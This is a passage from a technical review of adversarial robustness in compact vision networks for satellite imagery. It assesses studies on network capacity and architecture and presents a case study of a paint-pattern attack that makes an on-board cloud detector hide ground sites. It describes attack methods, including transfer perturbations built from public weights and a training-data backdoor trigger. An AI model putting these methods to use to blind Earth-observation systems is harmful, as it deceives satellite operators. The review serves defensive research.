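Each term in the sum is largest when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as the derivative beside it, which is exactly the change that FGSM makes. The loss then rises by about

ε · Σᵢ |∂L/∂xᵢ|.

The same argument applies to the margin, which the attacker wants to lower. It falls by about ε times its own summed absolute gradient, and the label flips when the fall equals the margin. The budget needed to flip the label is therefore roughly

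ε* ≈ m / Σᵢ |∂m/∂xᵢ|.

For pixel values between 0 and 1, a margin of 2 and a gradient sum of 100 give an ε* of 0.02, or about 5/255. Halving the margin or doubling the gradient sum would halve ε* to about 2.5/255.

As in the linear example, the number of parameters does not directly affect ε*. To first order, a small network can be less robust than a large one only if its margins are smaller or its gradients are steeper. The two quantities must be considered together, because multiplying every score by ten multiplies both by ten and leaves ε* unchanged.

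The formula assumes that the gradient stays the same as the image changes, which is only approximately true. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, tested how well this approximation holds. They trained many copies of one convolutional network on CIFAR-10, using several defences at several strengths, and attacked each with PGD at 0.5% of the pixel range (about 1.3/255). Vulnerability closely tracked the average size of the loss gradient, whichever defence they used. Steep gradients therefore explain most of the vulnerability at that budget. The usual budget of 8/255 is about six times as large, so curvature can matter more.

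### The size of the image

The linear example near the start of this report kept the weights fixed, so the attacker's leverage grew in proportion to the number of inputs. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that this overstates the effect. Designers normally start training with weights whose typical size shrinks as 1/√d, where d is the number of inputs, so that the scores do not explode. Adding up d gradients of size 1/√d gives a total that grows as √d. (The same correction reduces the expected effect of 13 spectral bands instead of three from a factor of 4.3 to about 2.1.)

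They proved this for a broad class of networks at the start of training, and the result barely depends on how the layers are arranged. The proof does not cover shortcut connections, which MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3 have. To check the result after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying pixels, and trained networks with equal numbers of parameters at each size. Accuracy stayed the same while vulnerability grew roughly as √d. Training against PGD attacks weakened the trend and, at high strength, removed it.

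People often enlarge 64-pixel EuroSAT tiles to 224 pixels to suit a network pretrained on ImageNet. By this reasoning, if an attacker can alter the enlarged image, the resizing could make the gradient sum 3.5 times larger and the perturbation budget needed to flip a label correspondingly smaller. An attacker who can alter only the original tile should gain little.

Trained networks with more realistic designs show a similar pattern. In *RobustART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) sampled networks from three "supernets", each of which contains many smaller networks that share weights. One supernet was based on MobileNetV3 and two on ResNet. When they changed only the size of the input images, which were ImageNet photographs, larger inputs made networks from all three supernets less robust.

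They also found that larger EfficientNet networks, which take larger images, were less robust to attacks that limit the change to each pixel value but more robust to attacks that limit the total change across the image. The first-order account predicts a difference of this kind, because a per-pixel limit allows more total change when an image has more pixels, while a fixed total limit does not. The apparent effect of network size may therefore be partly due to image size and how the attack limit is defined.

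### Does a network need capacity to be robust?

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on capacity, the range of functions a network can learn. They started with an MNIST network with two filters in its first layer, four in its second and 64 hidden units, then repeatedly doubled all three. They trained each size on clean images, FGSM images and PGD images, with a perturbation budget of 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 for the two attacks.

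Small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label, although they could learn to classify digits accurately from clean images. Larger networks learned to resist the attack, and the loss on adversarial images kept falling as capacity rose. Mądry and colleagues explain this geometrically. An ordinary classifier only needs a boundary that separates the training points, but a robust one needs a boundary that also stays outside a box around each point, which can require a much more complicated shape.

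The smallest network had roughly 13,000 weights, if its convolutions preserved the image's size. TakuNetV2 is not much larger, with 45,704 parameters, but MobileNetV2 has more than a hundred times as many as the smallest network. A budget of 0.3 is also almost ten times 8/255. The collapse is therefore a serious concern for the tiniest drone networks but much less of one for a MobileNet.

Separately from the collapse, Mądry and colleagues found that among networks trained only on clean images, larger ones resisted one-step attacks better. Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017) challenged this finding in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, which studied networks that label every pixel instead of the whole image. They compared E-Net, with 1.5 megabytes of weights (about 0.4 million parameters), with ICNet at 30.1 megabytes and Dilated-Net at 512.6 megabytes (about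 128 million parameters). They scored each network by the share of its clean IoU that it kept under attack, so that differences in clean performance did not distort the comparison.

The attacks degraded the two small networks about as much as the large one. Dilated-Net did better only under one-step attacks with perturbation budgets of 4/255 or more. The images showed street scenes, not overhead views.

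This is compatible with the collapse on MNIST, because Arnab and colleagues did not train any of these networks to resist attack. It weakens the idea that size alone protects a network without such training. But E-Net and ICNet rely heavily on shortcut connections, which may have made up for a real disadvantage of small size. Elsewhere in the study, networks built on ResNet, which has shortcuts, resisted attack better than those built on VGG, an older design without them. Dilated-Net allows a cleaner comparison, because it was tested with and without its "context" module. The module adds layers and improves clean accuracy, but it made the network slightly less robust on street scenes at every budget.

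The comparison of 49 designs on ImageNet by Tang and colleagues is the closest thing to a controlled test for classifiers. They trained all the convolutional networks with the same optimiser, schedule and image augmentation, and measured robustness as one minus the attack's success rate. Larger versions were more robust within most families, but wider versions of MobileNetV2, MobileNetV3 and ShuffleNetV2 were not reliably more robust than narrower ones. Increasing size did not help in the MobileNetV3 supernet either.

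This is the most direct evidence on whether choosing a wider MobileNet improves robustness, and it suggests there is little to gain without adversarial training. It also shows that networks of similar size can differ considerably in robustness. Two large networks, WRN-101-2 and RepVGG-B3, had nearly equal parameter counts and clean accuracy but scored 36.6% and 23.7% under PGD at 0.5/255.

### Capacity under adversarial training

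Network size has a different effect when the network has to learn from attacked images. Two papers from 2025, *MMARD* and *ProARD*, both assume that adversarial training works poorly in lightweight networks because they lack capacity. *MMARD* names MobileNetV2 and ResNet-18 as examples. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so "lightweight" covers a wide range here. A theoretical paper, *Bigger Is Safer* (2026), found that larger capacity reduced the number of extra examples a model needed under attack, but in a synthetic task with no images.

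The capacity a network needs for robustness depends on how well the training works. In 2017, the best CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, a ResNet with layers ten times the usual width, kept 45.8% accuracy under 20-step PGD with a perturbation budget of 8/255. *GRAPE* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports 51.70% for an ordinary ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training, under an attack with the same budget and number of steps.

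The paper's own method starts each block at a quarter of its usual internal width and widens blocks during training. New channels start with no influence on the output, so adding them does not disturb what the network has already learned. The full method adds each new set of channels to the block that seems most short of capacity, and includes a stabilising term that favours solutions in which small changes to the weights do little harm.

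| Training method (CIFAR-10, 8/255) | Parameters relative to ResNet-18 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 1.00 | 82.74% | 51.70% |
| Guided growth, no stabilising term | 0.75 | 82.82% | 53.28% |
| Stabilising term, no growth | 1.00 | 81.71% | 56.05% |
| Stabilising term, growth in fixed order | 1.00 | 82.51% | 56.52% |
| Full method | 0.79 | 82.43% | 56.94% |

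Ye and colleagues emphasise the gain in accuracy from 51.70% to 56.94% with 21.4% fewer parameters. Adding the stabilising term to a network that never grows accounts for 4.35 of those 5.24 points. Growth in a fixed order adds 0.47 points, and choosing where to grow adds another 0.42. These last two gains could be due to chance, since the standard error of a single accuracy near 56% on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images is about half a point.

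The saving in parameters is more convincing. The final network has roughly 9 million parameters and matches the full ResNet-18 with nearly the same amount of computation. This is evidence that some of ResNet-18's capacity was unnecessary for robustness, at least against PGD. The result is much weaker evidence about networks a quarter of that size. An AutoAttack result would make the accuracies easier to trust.

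Other experiments suggest that robustness depends on where a network's capacity is placed as well as on the total. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) found that removing some capacity from the deeper layers improved robustness. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022), which covers more than 1,200 adversarially trained networks, found that deep, narrow networks were more robust than wide, shallow ones that needed the same computation. *Robust Principles* (2023) also favours a lower width-to-depth ratio than ResNet-50's.

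Tang and colleagues found, by contrast, that a deeper final stage improved robustness in all three of their supernets. Training may explain the disagreement, since their supernets were trained on clean images. Extra late layers may produce larger margins in a network trained that way, whereas in adversarial training they may make it easier to memorise the attacked training images. Neither explanation has been tested directly. None of these studies used overhead images, so a designer should treat "deep and narrow" as a reasonable first guess for a satellite classifier and measure the result.

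### Three versions of MobileNet

*Impact of Architectural Modifications on Deep Learning Adversarial Robustness* (Juraev, Abuhamad and colleagues, 2024) compared MobileNetV2 with the two standard sizes of MobileNetV3 under FGSM, PGD and C&W attacks. The comparison used public ImageNet weights and 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one per class, that all fourteen networks in the study had labelled correctly.

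| Network | Parameters (millions) | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 3.50 | 97.63% |
| MobileNetV3-Small | 2.54 | 92.27% |
| MobileNetV3-Large | 5.48 | 91.10% |

The attacks succeeded less often against MobileNetV3-Small than against MobileNetV2, even though MobileNetV3-Small has about a quarter fewer parameters and lower clean accuracy. A smaller network is therefore not always easier to fool. The difference in attack success between the two versions of MobileNetV3 is small enough to be due to chance.

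Juraev and colleagues credit three features of MobileNetV3. One is squeeze-and-excitation, which averages each channel over the whole image and uses the averages to turn channels up or down. Another is hard-swish, an activation function (the non-linear step applied to each intermediate value) that replaces ReLU in many layers. ReLU sets negative values to zero, while hard-swish computes

x · min(max(x + 3, 0), 6) / 6.

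The last is improved batch normalisation, which rescales each channel to keep training stable.

MobileNetV3 differs from MobileNetV2 in all these respects at once, and an automated search also rearranged its layers, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of any one change. Testing hard-swish would require two versions of MobileNetV3 that differ only in the activation function, each trained several times to measure chance variation.

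The argument about normalisation is especially weak because MobileNetV2 also uses batch normalisation. The same study made a much better controlled comparison between versions of VGG with and without it. Batch normalisation raised the attack success rate by 3.93 percentage points for FGSM, 0.63 for PGD and 1.80 for C&W.

Training is another possible cause. The public weights for the two generations of MobileNet come from different training recipes. Tang and colleagues trained a wide MobileNetV3 twice, changing only the optimiser, the rule that updates the weights. Switching from stochastic gradient descent to AdamW raised its robustness under PGD from 11.4% to 21.6%, and its clean accuracy from 69.2% to 73.6%. The 10.2-point gain in robustness is larger than the gap between MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3-Large, though the attack settings differed. AdamW usually made ResNets less robust, so the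 benefit does not extend to all architectures.

*RobArch* (2023) is better evidence that activation functions matter, because it varies them separately in networks of about ResNet-50's size. The choice of function significantly affected robustness. Changing it only inside the squeeze-and-excitation blocks helped, but changing it both there and in the main layers gave worse results. If the two parts interact like this in a MobileNet, it may not make sense to credit either one separately. *RobArch* did not use overhead images either.

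### Could gradient masking explain the gap?

Two components of MobileNetV3 could make its gradients a poor guide for an attack. Hard-swish is flat for inputs below −3, so no gradient passes through it there. The gate that scales channels in squeeze-and-excitation is flat at both extremes, so an attack gets no gradient through the gate when a channel is fully on or off. Hard-swish and ReLU both have a flat region, although Juraev and colleagues argue that hard-swish avoids the saturation of ReLU.

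FGSM and PGD use only the sign of each gradient value, so small gradients alone do not cause masking. Masking can occur when the computer rounds the values to zero, or when the best direction at the starting point is no longer a good one a few levels away. Very confident predictions make rounding to zero more likely. Juraev and colleagues chose images that all fourteen networks classified correctly, which probably favours easy images with high confidence. Rounding should affect C&W less because its usual loss compares the raw scores.

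They mention gradient masking as a reason why batch normalisation might make VGG easier to attack. Masking usually has the opposite effect, because it makes adversarial images harder for a gradient-based attack to find and so lowers the measured success rate.

A one-step attack that beat a many-step attack at the same budget would suggest masking in MobileNetV3. So would perturbations that worked better when computed on another network than on MobileNetV3 itself, or a random search that succeeded where PGD had failed. The three-attack average cannot reveal any of these results. The best available hint is from the 2023 benchmark on overhead images, where MobileNetV3-Large ranked fifth under PGD but failed under AutoAttack. This is consistent with masking but does not prove it, because every other network also failed under AutoAttack.

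Whatever its cause, the gap has little practical value against an attacker who has the weights, because more than 90% of attacks still succeeded on the most robust of the three networks.

### Depthwise layers and a doubtful comparison

Depthwise-separable convolution, which nearly all compact networks use, may not itself make them vulnerable to adversarial attack. In *Generalized Depthwise-Separable Convolutions for Adversarially Robust and Efficient Neural Networks*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2021) replaced the standard convolutions in trained networks with a generalised depthwise form and preserved the networks' robustness.

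Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues (2026), in *Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems*, still suspect that layer type contributes to vulnerability. They ran FGSM on 500 photographs from Tiny ImageNet. At their smallest perturbation budget, the attack succeeded on 90.8% of images for MobileNetV2, 94.2% for ResNet-50 and 100% for EfficientNet-B0, which has 5.3 million parameters. EfficientNet-B0 uses squeeze-and-excitation, so its result appears to contradict Juraev and colleagues' explanation for MobileNetV3.

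The measurements of image quality cast doubt on all three rates. For EfficientNet-B0, the peak signal-to-noise ratio between clean and attacked images was 4.56 decibels at every budget. Taken literally, this is a typical pixel change of about 151 levels out of 255, which would severely degrade any image. Mukta and colleagues attribute the figure to the network's internal input scaling and exclude it from their comparison of image quality. But if the scaling also affected the attacked images, the 100% success rate is not evidence that the network is vulnerable.

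The attacks on the other two networks were also unequal. At a nominal ε of 0.05, the reported ratios imply a typical change of about 12 levels for ResNet-50 and 6 for MobileNetV2. Perturbations transferred between these two networks with 100% success at every budget, a higher rate than the white-box attack achieved on either network at the smallest budget. Transfer should normally be harder, so this result seems more likely to reflect a fault in the test than a property of depthwise layers.

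### Overfitting and scarce labels

Mei and colleagues suggested that some larger networks were less robust in their benchmark because they overfit. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues showed how this could happen in experiments on CIFAR-10. As training went on, the loss gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images, so the loss became more sensitive to small changes in images the network had not seen.

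The networks' error rate on test images kept falling throughout training, but the test loss began to rise after about 40 passes through the data. Vulnerability to attack tracked the loss rather than the error rate, so stopping training early worked as a mild defence, though it sacrificed the last few points of clean accuracy.

This is a concern for anyone who fine-tunes a compact network on UC Merced, where half the dataset is only 1,050 images. A long training run could make the classifier easier to attack even if its accuracy on clean images doesn't fall. Tracking the test loss, or preferably the accuracy under a short PGD attack, would reveal the problem. An experiment on overhead images would be needed to measure how large the effect is there.

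Adding data is the obvious remedy for overfitting. In *Demotivate Adversarial Defense in Remote Sensing*, Chan-Hon-Tong, Lenczner and Plyer (2021) tested this remedy on overhead images at ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory. They doubted that adversarial attacks threaten most mapping work, but wanted to know whether defences against them might help with a more common problem, which is that networks lose accuracy when moved to a new region.

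The first experiment used a U-Net, a segmentation network, to outline roofs in greyscale aerial images. The network was trained on the AIRS dataset in three ways: normally, with added images altered by FGSM, or with added ordinary images from two other datasets. Each version was then tested on AIRS and on images of the German town of Vaihingen, with and without an FGSM attack at 2/255. The table gives IoU, with the share of IoU kept under attack in brackets.

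| Training | AIRS, clean | AIRS, attacked | Vaihingen, clean | Vaihingen, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 74 | 63 (85%) | 58 | 44 (76%) |
| With FGSM images | 72 | 68 (94%) | 62 | 54 (87%) |
| With extra datasets | 85 | 77 (91%) | 80 | 69 (86%) |

Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues conclude that adversarial robustness appears unrelated to robustness across geography, and that extra data gives no protection from attack. The first conclusion is roughly right, since adversarial training improved the score on Vaihingen by only 4 points, compared with 22 for extra data. The second is too strong for this experiment, because the network trained with extra data kept a larger share of its performance under attack than the normal one did, and on Vaihingen it kept almost as large a share as the adversarially trained network. It also had the highest scores under attack of the three.

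Their second experiment supports their claim better. They trained object detectors with VGG or ResNet backbones on three overhead datasets, again with and without extra images. The extra images raised clean scores by 2 to 18 points but changed scores under attack by at most 2 points in either direction. A penalty on steep gradients raised the scores under attack in five of the six cases, by up to 19 points. Better generalisation to new images therefore did not make the detectors more robust, which is evidence against ordinary overfitting as the main cause of vulnerability. However, the networks were not compact, and the experiment used a one-step attack, which is a weak test of a defence that works by changing gradients.

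### Pretrained weights

Scarce labels also lead operators to use pretrained networks. Tang and colleagues found that pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet made networks more tolerant of natural noise but less robust under the worst of several attacks. Popular ways of augmenting the training images usually reduced this worst-case robustness too. These tests used ImageNet, so they do not show how a pretrained satellite classifier compares with one trained from scratch.

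Public weights create a more direct danger, which *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing* (Bai, Tian and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated on the UC Merced and AID datasets. The attacker had a public ImageNet network but no overhead images and no knowledge of the target system's labels. The attack computed a single perturbation that pushed chosen features of the public network to abnormally high values across 5,000 ordinary photographs. The strongest version targeted 12 features that tend to vary together. The perturbation budget was 16/255, twice the usual one.

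Bai and colleagues then added the perturbation to overhead images and fed these to classifiers built from the same public networks. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 94.48% to 14.35% on UC Merced and from 90.44% to 6.82% on AID. They had retrained only the last layer, so the other layers were identical to those in the public network. Fine-tuning every layer might make the attack less effective.

The study tested its two compact networks, MobileNetV3-Large and EfficientNet-B0, only against perturbations computed on ResNets and VGGs. On UC Merced, MobileNetV3-Large's accuracy fell from 93.81% to between 58.91% and 72.78%, depending on the network used to compute the perturbation, and EfficientNet-B0's fell from 90.29% to between 41.42% and 67.06%. Perturbations computed on public MobileNet weights would probably do more damage to a classifier built from those weights, since ResNet-50's accuracy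 on UC Merced was 38.95% under a perturbation from ResNet-18 and less than half that under one from the matching public network.

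## A case study of a cloud detector small enough for a satellite

Clouds cover about two thirds of the Earth's surface at any moment, so much satellite imagery is of little use. CloudScout is a compact network that filters out cloudy images in orbit. Du, Law and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks against a Satellite-borne Multispectral Cloud Detector*, rebuilt this network and designed a pattern of exterior paints to fool it. They assumed that the attacker could alter only the ground, whereas in most of the experiments described so far the attacker could alter the image file.

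### CloudScout and the cost of a false cloud

The European Space Agency (ESA) designed its PhiSat-1 (Φ-Sat-1) mission to show that a satellite could usefully run such a network. The satellite went into orbit on 3 September 2020, according to *TinyML Enhances CubeSat Mission Capabilities* (2026). CloudScout labels an image tile "cloudy" if it predicts that clouds cover at least 70% of it, and "not cloudy" otherwise. The satellite sends only the "not cloudy" tiles to the ground. Giuffrida, Diana and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *CloudScout* that a "cloudy" label loses the whole tile, including any clear ground between the clouds.

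The mission therefore required that false alarms, which are clear tiles that the network labels cloudy, make up at most 1.2% of images, whereas overall accuracy had to reach only 85%. Giuffrida and colleagues doubled the penalty for false alarms during training. On the flight hardware, an Intel Myriad 2 chip, the network reached 92% accuracy with 1.03% false alarms. It took 325 milliseconds per tile and drew 1.8 watts. An attacker who wants to keep a place out of the satellite's images has to cause false alarms, the error that the designers tried hardest to prevent.

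Some landscapes cause errors without an attacker. The network misclassified eight of the 24 difficult scenes on which Giuffrida and colleagues tested it. Two of the eight were false alarms, and both showed ice as well as some cloud. The network gave a 99% probability of "cloudy" for a view of the Aral Sea with 35% cloud cover. Giuffrida and colleagues suggest that a thermal band would help to separate ice from cloud. But the flight board's compiler accepted no more than three bands, so they used a statistical method to choose three of the 13 that the Sentinel-2 satellites record: band 1 (coastal aerosol, in the violet), band 2 (blue) and band 8 (near-infrared).

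### The rebuilt detector

Du and colleagues trained their own version of CloudScout on Sentinel-2 images, using the same three bands. It has four convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and 1,292,546 weights. At 32 bits per weight it takes up 4.93 MB, just under the mission's 5 MB limit, which kept the file small enough to upload during flight. It labelled 95.07% of test tiles correctly and mislabelled 2.46% of clear tiles as cloudy.

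The rebuilt detector is similar to the network that flew, but not identical. Giuffrida and colleagues describe a network with 13 convolutional layers and a size of 2.1 MB at 16 bits per weight, which implies about 1.1 million weights. They had 26,834 images for the last stage of training, compared with 1,356 for the rebuilt detector. The experiments on overfitting suggested that scarce training data may make a network easier to attack, so the rebuilt detector could be somewhat more fragile than the original.

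### What the attack optimised

Du and colleagues searched for a single square pattern, 100 pixels wide, that would make the detector label almost any clear tile as cloudy. The pattern covers 3.8% of a 512×512 tile, whereas real clouds must cover 70% for a tile to be labelled cloudy. They pasted the pattern into 2,000 clear tiles at random positions and angles, with random changes in brightness, and used the detector's gradients to adjust the pattern so that the cloud score rose.

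The pattern also had to be paintable, at least in principle. Du and colleagues measured the light that 80 exterior paints reflect, converted each measurement to Sentinel-2's 13 bands, and required every pixel of the pattern to be a mixture of those paints. A printability term in the loss favoured mixtures close to a single existing paint, which would be easier to reproduce.

A camouflage term made the pattern resemble hills or desert in visible light. This is possible because the detector uses bands 1, 2 and 8, while an analyst viewing an ordinary colour image sees bands 2, 3 and 4. A surface can therefore look like a cloud in near-infrared and like sand to the analyst. Fooling the detector and camouflaging the pattern conflict only in band 2, which the detector and the colour image share.

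Du and colleagues tested each finished pattern on 400 other clear tiles.

| What the attack optimised | Accuracy on clear tiles | Average cloud score |
|---|---|---|
| No pattern | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Cloud score, any colours | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Cloud score, paint mixtures only | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| Paint mixtures and hill camouflage | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Paint mixtures and desert camouflage | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| Paint mixtures and printability | 0.19 | 0.75 |
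| Paint mixtures, printability and hill camouflage | 0.28 | 0.70 |
| Paint mixtures, printability and desert camouflage | 0.37 | 0.61 |

The accuracy in the first row is 1.00 because Du and colleagues kept only tiles that the detector had already labelled clear. Each accuracy under attack is therefore one minus the attack's success rate. With 400 tiles, the standard error is about two percentage points, so the gap between 0.12 and 0.14 could easily be due to chance.

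Limiting the attacker to real paints weakened the attack surprisingly little. The detector's accuracy rose only from 0.03 to 0.12, so the paints could produce most of what the attack needed in three bands. Requiring the pattern to be both printable and usable as desert camouflage weakened the attack more, but the pattern would still have kept 63% of the clear tiles from reaching the ground.

Du and colleagues report no control result for an unoptimised pattern, such as a plain white square of the same size. If white paint alone fooled the detector half the time, an attacker would need neither the weights nor an algorithm. This is worth checking because CloudScout makes errors on icy scenes, although a cloud-free view of Lake Erie's ice did not fool it, scoring only 9%.

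### Why more bands helped more than more weights

Du and colleagues tested three variants of the detector. The first widened every layer by a factor of √2, which roughly doubles the number of weights because a layer's weights grow with both its inputs and its outputs. The second doubled the size by adding two convolutional layers, and the third took all 13 bands as input. They optimised a new pattern against each variant, using paint mixtures and the printability term, so the fair comparison is with the 0.19 in the previous table.

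| Detector | Accuracy on clear tiles under attack | Average cloud score under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 3 bands | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Two more convolutional layers | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| Wider layers | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| 13 bands | 0.96 | 0.14 |

The gain from extra layers is small enough to be chance. The gain from width looks real, but the attack still succeeded on 62% of tiles. This fits the earlier finding that capacity alone does little to make a network robust without adversarial training. With 13 bands, the attack succeeded on only 4% of tiles.

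Du and colleagues suggest that the attack failed because it is hard to bias 13 channels at once. The difficulty probably comes from the paints. To fool a three-band detector, a mixture only has to look like cloud in bands 1, 2 and 8, but to fool a 13-band detector it has to look like cloud in every band. The attacker can vary the proportions of eighty paints, but if most of them have similar spectra outside visible light, no mixture will come close to matching cloud in all 13 bands.

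Some bands may be impossible to fake with paint. Sentinel-2's band 10 records light at about 1,375 nanometres, where water vapour absorbs nearly all sunlight before it reaches the ground. High cloud is bright in this band because it is above most of the vapour, while a painted surface is almost black. Low cloud is dark there too, so the detector can't rely on band 10 alone. The thermal band that Giuffrida and colleagues wanted for telling ice from cloud would have a similar advantage, since a painted surface would have to match a cloud's temperature as well as its colour.

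None of this protects against an attacker who can alter the image file, because that attacker can set all 13 bands independently. The extra bands help the defender only to the extent that physics limits which combinations of band values an attacker can produce. Without that limit, the earlier calculations suggest that extra bands, if anything, help the attacker.

Bishoff, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the robustness of deep multispectral segmentation models against natural perturbations*, found no such benefit when the attacker could tamper with training data. They altered 10% of the training images so that a network would later mistake foliage for buildings whenever a small black line appeared. The attack succeeded on 92.4% of the targeted pixels with red, green and blue input, and on 93.2% with near-infrared added. Their network used a ResNet-50, which is far larger than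 CloudScout, and gained one band instead of ten. The result does not contradict Du and colleagues', because nothing in the altered training data trains the network to check the trigger against another band.

The 0.96 figure may also overstate the protection against paint. The 13-band detector was tested only against the attack with the printability term, which pulls each mixture towards a single paint. That restriction weakened the attack by 7 points with three bands and could weaken it much more with 13, where the attack may depend on precise mixtures. Adding paints or other materials to the set of 80 can only widen the attacker's choice, so the attacker would do at least as well if the search found the best pattern.

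The simulated paints may also have been too dark in the infrared. Du and colleagues multiplied each paint's reflectance by the spectrum of sunlight before pasting it into the tiles. But the tiles already recorded reflectance, which has the brightness of sunlight divided out. Sunlight at the ground is more than five times weaker in Sentinel-2's two longest-wavelength bands than in blue light, so this step would make every paint look dark in those bands, where many clouds are bright. The attack succeeded against a three-band detector, which ignores those two bands. Some of the apparent robustness of the 13-band detector, which uses them, could come from this mismatch.

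All the accuracies under attack come from clear tiles, so a useless detector that never reported cloud would score 1.00. Du and colleagues say that the larger detectors were slightly worse at detecting clouds, which suggests nothing so extreme, but they give no accuracy on cloudy tiles. That accuracy, along with an attack using 13 bands and unlimited colours, would do much to show whether the paint, the search or a bias against reporting cloud explains the result.

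If the result holds, extra bands would still be a defence that adds few weights, because only the first layer's filters have to grow. In a first layer with 128 filters of 3×3 pixels, going from three bands to 13 would add 9 × 10 × 128 = 11,520 weights, less than 1% of the rebuilt detector's total. Du and colleagues conclude that satellites need more powerful computers than PhiSat-1's, but the limit on CloudScout's bands came from its compiler. The satellite's camera matched ten of Sentinel-2's 13 bands, so even without that limit a real CloudScout could not have copied the 13-band detector exactly.

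### How close this is to a real attack

Du and colleagues pasted their patterns into image files but did not paint any in the real world. At 20 metres per pixel, a 100-pixel pattern would be 2 kilometres wide and cover 4 square kilometres, which they point out is smaller than some airports and solar farms. However, the same pattern would cover 36 square kilometres at the 60-metre resolution of CloudScout's training tiles and about 56 at the 75-metre resolution of PhiSat-1's own camera.

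Smaller patterns were much less effective. Four squares of 50×50 pixels cover the same total area as the large one, but accuracy was 0.62 when they were close together and 0.87 when they were spread out. With six squares, it was 0.63 close together and 0.72 spread out. The attack seems to need one large continuous surface, which is harder to hide and to get permission for than several scattered roofs.

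The simulation also omitted much of what would alter the paint's appearance before the image reached the network. *Domain Adaptation for Satellite-Borne Hyperspectral Cloud Detection* (2023) describes how PhiSat-1 corrected brightness and geometry, aligned the bands and normalised the values before CloudScout received a tile. Small alignment errors would blur a pattern that depends on exact combinations of bands. Haze, dust and fading would also change the colours. Random changes in brightness during optimisation cover only some of this variation.

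Du and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the weights, citing the published details of CloudScout's design and training data. Someone could use those details to build a substitute, as Du and colleagues did, but the details don't include the weights used on the satellite. They could have measured how well the attack transfers by training a second detector from scratch and testing the same pattern on it. The operators also planned to upload improved weights during the mission, which they could do faster than an attacker could repaint 4 square kilometres.

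One reason to take the attack seriously is that it requires no access to the satellite. Thummala, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Threats to Spacecraft*, argue that an attacker who gained command of a spacecraft would probably corrupt or delete the model outright, since that is simpler than crafting deceptive images. A painted pattern is therefore more useful to attackers who can't gain command. It would also work only if the operator didn't notice that one site always appeared cloudy, even on days when weather data showed clear sky. An operator who sent down a random sample of the rejected tiles would discover the trick fairly soon.

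### On-board networks since 2021

Newer designs could limit how much of an image a false cloud hides. *Efficient FPGA-accelerated Convolutional Neural Networks for Cloud Detection on CubeSats* (2025) describes a later version of CloudScout that marks clouds pixel by pixel. A satellite using it could blank out the cloudy areas and send the rest, so if an attacker's pattern fooled the network only in the pixels it covered, little else would be hidden. To hide a whole tile, the attacker would have to make the network mark cloud far beyond the pattern's edges.

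ESA's PhiSat-2 had four AI applications on board at launch, including cloud detection and vessel detection, according to Open Cosmos, which built the satellite. The cloud detector can serve as a preliminary step for other applications, according to KP Labs' *Boosting in orbit cloud detection with AI* (2024). If a vessel detector skips tiles labelled "cloudy", one false label could make it miss every ship in a harbour. ESA scheduled the satellite's operational phase for April 2025 to March 2026.

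Networks can now also be updated in orbit. Joukhadar (2026), in *Flight Demonstration of On Orbit Model Adaptation on the SpIRIT*, reports fine-tuning a cloud detector aboard a nanosatellite, using newly captured images and labels sent from the ground. This could stop an adversarial pattern optimised against the old weights from working, but it also gives an attacker who can corrupt the labels a new way to compromise the detector.

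No published study from 2024 to 2026 appears to have attacked an Earth-observation network that has flown. In February 2026, *Risk Assessment for ML-Based Applications in Satellite Systems* (Shigol, Peled and colleagues) still described the robustness of machine learning in space as largely unexamined. The paper scores risks but does not test a network.

Thummala and colleagues ran an experiment in NASA's simulated flight software, using malware to add random noise to footage of the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars. A crater classifier then failed to find the craters. The noise replaces each pixel value with a random draw whose average is the original value, and a pixel at level 100 typically shifts by about 10 levels. No algorithm chose those shifts to fool the network, so the experiment tests the effect of natural noise and provides little evidence about adversarial robustness.

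The closest later test on satellite images is *Multi-Layer Adversarial Detection for Ship Segmentation on NVIDIA Jetson Orin*, by Bouhlal and Brust at the German Aerospace Center. They attacked a network that outlines ships, running it on a small computer designed for drones and robots. In their published example, FGSM with a budget of about 5/255 was enough to make the network miss a ship. Their five-step PGD attack used a budget of about 26/255, more than three times the usual 8/255. The network has not flown, and they did not compare it with a hardened one because they were testing whether a system can detect altered images as they arrive.

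## Tests of localisation errors in aerial object detectors

An object detector can give the wrong label, which is the only error a classifier can make, but it can also miss an object, report one that isn't there, or draw a box in the wrong place. Most attacks on aerial detectors try to hide objects, and most tests with printed patches record only the detector's confidence, so there is little evidence about misplaced boxes.

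Compact detectors are also rare in these experiments. The clear cases are YOLOv5n (about 1.9 million parameters), YOLOv5s (about 7.2 million) and YOLOv11n (about 3 million). The usual target is YOLOv3, which has more than 60 million.

### What a detector outputs

A detector starts with a convolutional backbone, which turns the image into a grid of features much as a classifier does. In the YOLO family (short for "you only look once"), further layers predict boxes directly from each grid cell. YOLOv3 predicts three candidate boxes per cell on each of three grids, the finest for small objects and the coarsest for large ones. An image of 416 × 416 pixels produces 10,647 candidates.

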